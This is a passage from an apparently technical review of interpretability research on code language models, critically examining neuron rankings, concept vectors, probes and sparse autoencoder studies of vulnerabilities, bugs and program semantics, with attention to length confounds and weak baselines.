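where $m$ is the average of the largest attention weight and $H$ is the entropy of the weights. Suppose a head ignores the code completely and spreads its attention evenly over all tokens. For a safe function of 100 tokens, the largest weight is 0.01 and the entropy is $\ln 100$, or 4.61. For a vulnerable function of 400 tokens, they are 0.0025 and 5.99. The head's score is then about −0.70, more strongly negative than the −0.49 of the top-ranked "safety detector".

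The paper doesn't compare the lengths of the vulnerable and safe functions, but its counts of active units suggest that they differ. Vulnerable functions averaged about 25,000 to 220,000 active units per layer, and safe ones about 5,000 to 15,000. The authors describe taking these counts from the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, which have 2,304 coordinates per token, so the totals must cover many tokens and would grow with the length of the function. Length could also affect the neuron ranking, depending on how the authors combined a neuron's activations over the tokens of a function. Repeating the analysis on pairs of vulnerable and safe functions of equal length would show how much of each finding depends on length.

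### Training the selected neurons instead of removing them

Other recent work on insecure code changes the model without switching neurons off. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) works with a direction in the activations rather than single neurons. In *GoodVibe*, Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026) select "security neurons" and train only those.

They ask a model whether a piece of code is secure, with 0 and 1 as the possible answers, and calculate how quickly the error changes with each neuron's activation. They count the outputs of the model's linear layers as neurons and keep the 50 with the highest scores in each layer. Unlike PLS, their score doesn't multiply this rate of change by the activation, so it can select a neuron that is usually close to zero and could be switched off with little effect. They then fine-tune the weights leading into the selected neurons on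 secure code, making neurons with similar scores change together.

On new test prompts, the share of C++ answers that an automated judge rated as secure rose from 35.1% to 87.5%, averaged over six models. In Java it rose from 59.3% to 76.0%. Scores on general benchmarks fell by about 1% on average. The method trains an average of only 1.9 million parameters out of several billion.

The improvement doesn't show that the selected neurons stored the model's security knowledge before training. LoRA, a standard method that trains small added matrices without choosing neurons, did equally well on C++ (87.4%). Training can also give a neuron a new role. For Java, adding the instruction "write code in a secure manner" to the prompt raised the untrained models to 75.0%, almost as high as the trained ones. The models could evidently already write more secure Java than they did by default, and training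 may mostly have made them more likely to do so.

The programming-language study also trained the modules containing its selected neurons, with mixed results. After training for Python, Llama-3.1-8B solved 46% of the problems on another benchmark, compared with 42% after LoRA and 36% before either. For JavaScript, LoRA was ahead by 52% to 44%. All the scores are multiples of two percentage points, which is consistent with 50 problems per language, so the advantage in Python amounts to two problems. The benefit was more consistent in languages that the training didn't target, where performance fell by an average of 2.6%, compared with 7.0% for LoRA. The neurons' specialisation could explain this, but the method also trained fewer parameters than LoRA. Training the same number of parameters in randomly chosen modules would distinguish between the two explanations.

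## Comparing single neurons with combinations of neurons

The ablation experiments switched off many neurons together, but each neuron was selected by its own score. Selecting neurons individually can miss a property that a network represents as a difference between neurons' activations. Suppose neuron A responds to both a method's length and its branching, while neuron B responds only to length. Here are their activations on four simple methods and four complex ones of matching lengths.

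| | Simple methods | Complex methods |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Neuron B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| A minus B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The best cut-off on A classifies five of the eight methods correctly, and no cut-off on B gets more than four. A cut-off of 0.5 on A minus B gets all eight right. A weighted combination like this one, with weights 1 and −1, is called a direction. The threshold test would discard B as useless, although B supplies the length that has to be subtracted from A.

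A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on every other. The best direction therefore separates a given set of programs at least as well as the best neuron. But directions, like probes, can overfit. With 200 programs and several thousand neurons, some direction will almost always separate the programs perfectly under any labelling, even a random one.

### Concept activation vectors

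One way to find a direction for a chosen property is to compute a concept activation vector. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses striped textures as an example. A researcher collects photos of striped objects and random photos, records a layer's activations for both, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, which is a line if there are two neurons and a plane if there are three. To test whether the network uses the concept, the researcher then calculates how the output changes as the activations move slightly along the vector.

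In *Do Neural Transformers Learn Human-Defined Concepts?*, Ferretti and Saletta (2022) adapted the idea to code. They had studied single neurons in an earlier paper that year, *Towards the evolutionary assessment of neural transformers trained on source code*, and now studied whole layers. They fine-tuned CuBERT, a 24-layer transformer for code, into two vulnerability detectors for Java, one for division by zero and one for excessively large memory allocations. A neuron here is one coordinate of a layer's output, with one activation per token. Each layer has 1,024 neurons and the input has 512 positions, so the linear classifier receives 524,288 numbers per method.

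Ferretti and Saletta trained such classifiers for four properties: a complexity above 10, a cast to an integer, at least 12 square brackets, and both taking and returning an array. Accuracy for complexity was about 91% in every layer, and for casts it was between 80% and 90%. Accuracy with random labels was about 50%, so these scores must be for methods the classifier hadn't seen.

The complexity score may again reflect length rather than complexity. The classifier receives every position separately, and if a method is shorter than 512 tokens, padding presumably fills the remaining positions. The classifier could then infer length from where the padding begins. That would also explain why it predicts complexity as well from the first layer as from the last.

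To measure a concept's influence on the detector's verdict, Ferretti and Saletta took 100 methods that the detector had correctly called vulnerable and counted how many lay on the concept's side of the boundary, rather than calculating changes in the output as Kim and colleagues do. The resulting "sensitivity" measures how common the concept is in vulnerable code. If every vulnerable example contained a cast, the sensitivity to casts would be 100% even for a detector that ignored them.

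Their second test is more informative. Ferretti and Saletta used an evolutionary algorithm to generate Java methods from a grammar over 12 generations, favouring those furthest on the concept's side of the boundary. The methods are grammatical but meaningless, and they treated them as safe. They then compared the detector's classifications of the half with the strongest concept signal and the half with the weakest. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies in Saletta's thesis, which are given to one decimal place.

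| Detector | Concept | Sensitivity | Called vulnerable, strong signal | Called vulnerable, weak signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory allocation | Cast to integer | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| | Square brackets | 74% | 10% | 20% |
| | Complexity | 58% | 10% | 20% |
| | Array to array | 26% | 50% | 30% |
| Division by zero | Cast to integer | 95% | 70% | 40% |
| | Square brackets | 84% | 60% | 40% |
| | Complexity | 82% | 30% | 30% |
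| | Array to array | 15% | 80% | 50% |

The sensitivity scores disagree with the measured effects of strengthening a property's signal, so they are a poor guide to what influences the detectors. Casts have the highest sensitivity score for the memory detector, but a stronger cast signal made that detector less likely to answer "vulnerable". Taking and returning an array has the lowest score for both detectors, but a stronger signal for it made both more likely to answer "vulnerable".

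The evolved programs are also an imperfect test, because the two halves may differ in more than the concept and the programs are very different from normal code. When the grammar forced a division by zero into every program, the detector for that flaw detected it in at most about 30% of them.

### What a program does when it runs

A parser can determine all four of these properties from a method's text. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked instead for information about a program's behaviour. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot handles markers and moves around an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles. Each training example shows five pairs of grids, followed by a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The programs are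 random sequences of six to ten operations, without loops or conditionals. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

The training text never shows the grid in the middle of a run. Jin and Rinard trained probes on the model's activations as it wrote each operation, to recover the robot's state at that point in the run. The state consists of the direction the robot faces, its offset from its starting square, and whether an obstacle is in front of it. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. A linear probe, which can read only directions in activation space, scored 63.2%. Probes with one and two hidden layers scored 79.1% and 82.3%.

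A nonlinear combination of neurons can therefore detect a property that a direction detects poorly, just as a direction can detect one that single neurons miss. But a more powerful probe is also more likely to compute the property itself instead of reading it from the activations. For example, the activations might contain only the starting grids and a list of the operations so far, and the probe might have learned to execute those operations.

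To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the operations mean. For example, if the robot starts facing north, the program `move`, `turnRight`, `move` normally leaves it one square up and one to the right. A "flipped" version swaps left and right turns, so the robot ends one square up and one to the left. In an "adversarial" version, `move` turns the robot left and `turnRight` moves it forward, so it ends one square to the left, facing south. Jin and Rinard recomputed the robot's states under each version and trained new probes to predict them from the old activations. If the activations contained only a list of operations, the probes should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. Random labels couldn't test this, because even a probe that executed the list would fail to predict them.

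| Probe | Original meanings | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents the original ones. The control also revealed a false positive early in training, when the model's programs were so repetitive that probes scored equally highly with the original and flipped meanings.

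The flipped version is the fairer comparison, and its gap is only 1.7 to 5.9 points. In the adversarial version, four of the five operations turn the robot, compared with two in the original version. The robot's direction therefore changes more often and is probably harder to predict, regardless of what the activations contain.

Another possible cause of the gap is that the prompt includes the finished grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. This information could help a probe predict the robot's state late in the program, but it would make a probe for the flipped meanings less accurate. Comparing the gap at the first operations with the gap at the last ones would help separate the two explanations. Jin and Rinard didn't alter the activations, so their experiment is evidence that program states can be decoded from them, but not that the model uses those states.

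### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Probes and concept vectors require a researcher to choose the property first, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns directions without labels. Like the autoencoders that Saletta and Ferretti trained on Java methods, it reproduces its input, but its middle layer is much wider than the input instead of narrower. One sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 Small expands the 768 coordinates of a layer's output into 24,576 units, called features.

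For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes one weighted sum per feature and sets it to zero if it falls below a threshold. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that feature's own direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. In one common version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features}).$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. In the superposition example, the two neurons output (1, 0) for string handling, (0, 1) for file handling and (1, 1) for arithmetic. An autoencoder with one feature for each can rebuild (1, 1) perfectly from the arithmetic feature alone or from the other two together. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the arithmetic feature and 0.2 for the other two, so training favours the arithmetic feature. The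 autoencoder would also label code as arithmetic if it handles both strings and files, because that code produces (1, 1) too.

### Bugs in Java functions

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, tested whether sparse autoencoder features can distinguish buggy functions from their fixed versions. They used sparse autoencoders trained by others on two general-purpose models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, which they did not fine-tune. They ranked the features by the average absolute difference in activation between the two versions of a function. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the top features from 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

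| Dataset | Bugs | Best F1 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 90 | 0.89 | Gemma 2B |
| Defects4J | 488 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
| HumanEval with inserted bugs | 162 | 0.67 | Gemma 2B |

Half of the functions are buggy, so always answering "buggy" gives an F1 of 0.67. The HumanEval result is no better than that. The 0.89 comes from about 36 test functions, so one function changes accuracy by nearly three percentage points. If Melo and colleagues used test scores to pick the best layer and number of features, the figure is too high. The Defects4J result, from about 195 test functions, is the most reliable of the three.

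For comparison, Melo and colleagues fine-tuned three transformers, including GraphCodeBERT, and trained simpler classifiers on the words in each function. The best feature-based classifiers did better. But fine-tuning a whole transformer on the roughly 144 training functions in GitBug-Java is likely to work badly, so beating the fine-tuned transformers is not very impressive. A random forest trained on the raw activations would have been a better comparison, because without one, the better results could be due to the language models' activations rather than the features.

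The ranking also doesn't account for whether a feature's activation rises or falls. A feature whose activation rises by 2 in half of the fixes and falls by 2 in the other half gets the same score as one that always rises by 2. The top features may therefore respond to edits in general. In one example, a feature in GPT-2 Small is more active where a function assembles a database URL and adds a slash too early. The fixed version assembles the same URL, so the feature may respond to URLs rather than to the bug. The study didn't ablate or steer any features.

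### Correct and incorrect Python

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, did both. They asked Gemma-2-2b, the model from the vulnerability study, to solve short Python problems and counted a solution as correct if it passed three tests. They recorded feature activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so a feature can indicate whether the model is likely to succeed but can't detect a mistake in the finished program.

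To find features that predict success or failure, the researchers compared each feature's average activation on solved and failed problems. They used the t-statistic, which is the difference between the averages divided by its estimated sampling error. They searched more than 400,000 features across all 26 layers. Among 400,000 features unrelated to the outcome, the highest t-statistic would typically be about 4.6 by chance, assuming normally distributed errors. The selected features were not far above that, at 5.1 for success and 5.7 for failure.

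Tahimic and Cheng report that the failure feature detects errors reliably, with an F1 of 0.821, but always predicting failure would apparently score slightly higher, at 0.824. Their percentages are consistent with a test set of 388 problems, of which the model solved 116 and failed 272. If these counts are right, the feature predicted failure for 381 problems, including 113 of the 116 that the model solved, and always predicting failure would have given one more correct prediction.

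The success feature has a much lower F1, 0.504, but always predicting success would score only 0.460. The success feature is therefore more informative than the error feature at the chosen cut-offs. This contradicts the authors' conclusion that errors are detectable and correctness is not. Neither feature is a strong predictor, since each would put a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one failed problem in the right order about 60% of the time.

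For steering, Tahimic and Cheng selected a different feature, which was active more often on solved problems than on failed ones. They added 29 times its direction to the activations as the model wrote its answers. This fixed 11 of the failed solutions (4.04%) and broke 17 of the correct ones (14.66%). In one fixed solution, the original function set every character's count to zero, and the steered model wrote a loop that counted the characters correctly. The improvement over no steering is statistically significant, but this test is easy to pass because the unsteered model always gives the same answer and so never fixes anything.

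The authors suggest steering only when the failure feature predicts an error. This would hardly help with the cut-off they used, because the feature predicts an error for nearly every problem.

They also ablated the steering feature by changing the model's weights so that no component could write along its direction. This broke 83.6% of the correct solutions, compared with 19.0% for a control feature that didn't distinguish solved from failed problems. The model often wrote only comments or nothing at all. The model evidently needs this direction to produce code, but that doesn't show that the direction represents correctness. The feature directly makes spaces, tabs and comments more likely as the next token, so the direction may be involved in starting or formatting an answer.

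The control was a single feature from layer 1, while the ablated feature was in layer 16. Features from layer 16 that were equally active on the same prompts would be fairer controls.

Steering towards failure was even less successful. Tahimic and Cheng used a coefficient of 287, and the model repeated the digit 8. The control feature also ruined the output at that strength, so the result is not evidence of an effect specific to the chosen feature.

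### Features depend on how the autoencoder was trained

A sparse autoencoder's features depend partly on how many of them may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *Sparse but Wrong* on artificial data built from 50 known directions, with 11 active at a time on average. An autoencoder that used 11 features on average recovered all the directions. One limited to five mixed several directions into each feature, and one that used 18 mixed some of the directions.

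With too few active features, training favours incorrect directions because they give a lower reconstruction error. The autoencoder limited to five active features had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true directions under the same limit. Mixing directions that tend to occur together lets one feature reconstruct part of what would otherwise require another. In code, loops usually come with indentation, so a "loop" feature could include some of the direction for indentation, and ablating it would disturb both.

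Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most sparse autoencoders in common use have too few active features. Both code studies used ready-made autoencoders, so some of the features they found may be mixtures of this kind.

A clear description of a feature is not enough to show that the network learned it. Melo and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on automatic interpretability tests as features from trained models. Some of what looks like a learned representation may therefore come from patterns in the input text.

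### The same property, three ways

An autoencoder feature can't do better than the best weighted sum of neurons on a yes-or-no test that uses a single cut-off. The feature's activation is itself a weighted sum of neurons, except that low values of the sum are set to zero, so any cut-off on the feature matches a cut-off on the sum. A probe trained on the raw activations could, in principle, find the same weights. The feature may still be useful when labelled examples are scarce, because the autoencoder learns its weights without labels.

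Only experiments can settle whether a feature beats the best single neuron. Melo and colleagues mention one relevant result from outside code, Chaudhary and Geiger's finding that features in GPT-2 Small separated geographic facts less well than individual neurons did.

None of the code studies described here compares the best neuron, a probe and a sparse autoencoder feature on the same property. Cyclomatic complexity would be a good property to test, because a parser can label thousands of methods quickly. A researcher could take one layer of a model with a public sparse autoencoder, pair complex and simple methods of equal length, and use half of the pairs to select the best neuron and feature and train the probe. Comparing their accuracy on the other half would show how much the probe and the feature improve on the neuron. The researcher could then ablate each of the three while the model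 completes partly written methods, to test whether any of them affects the branching in the code it writes.
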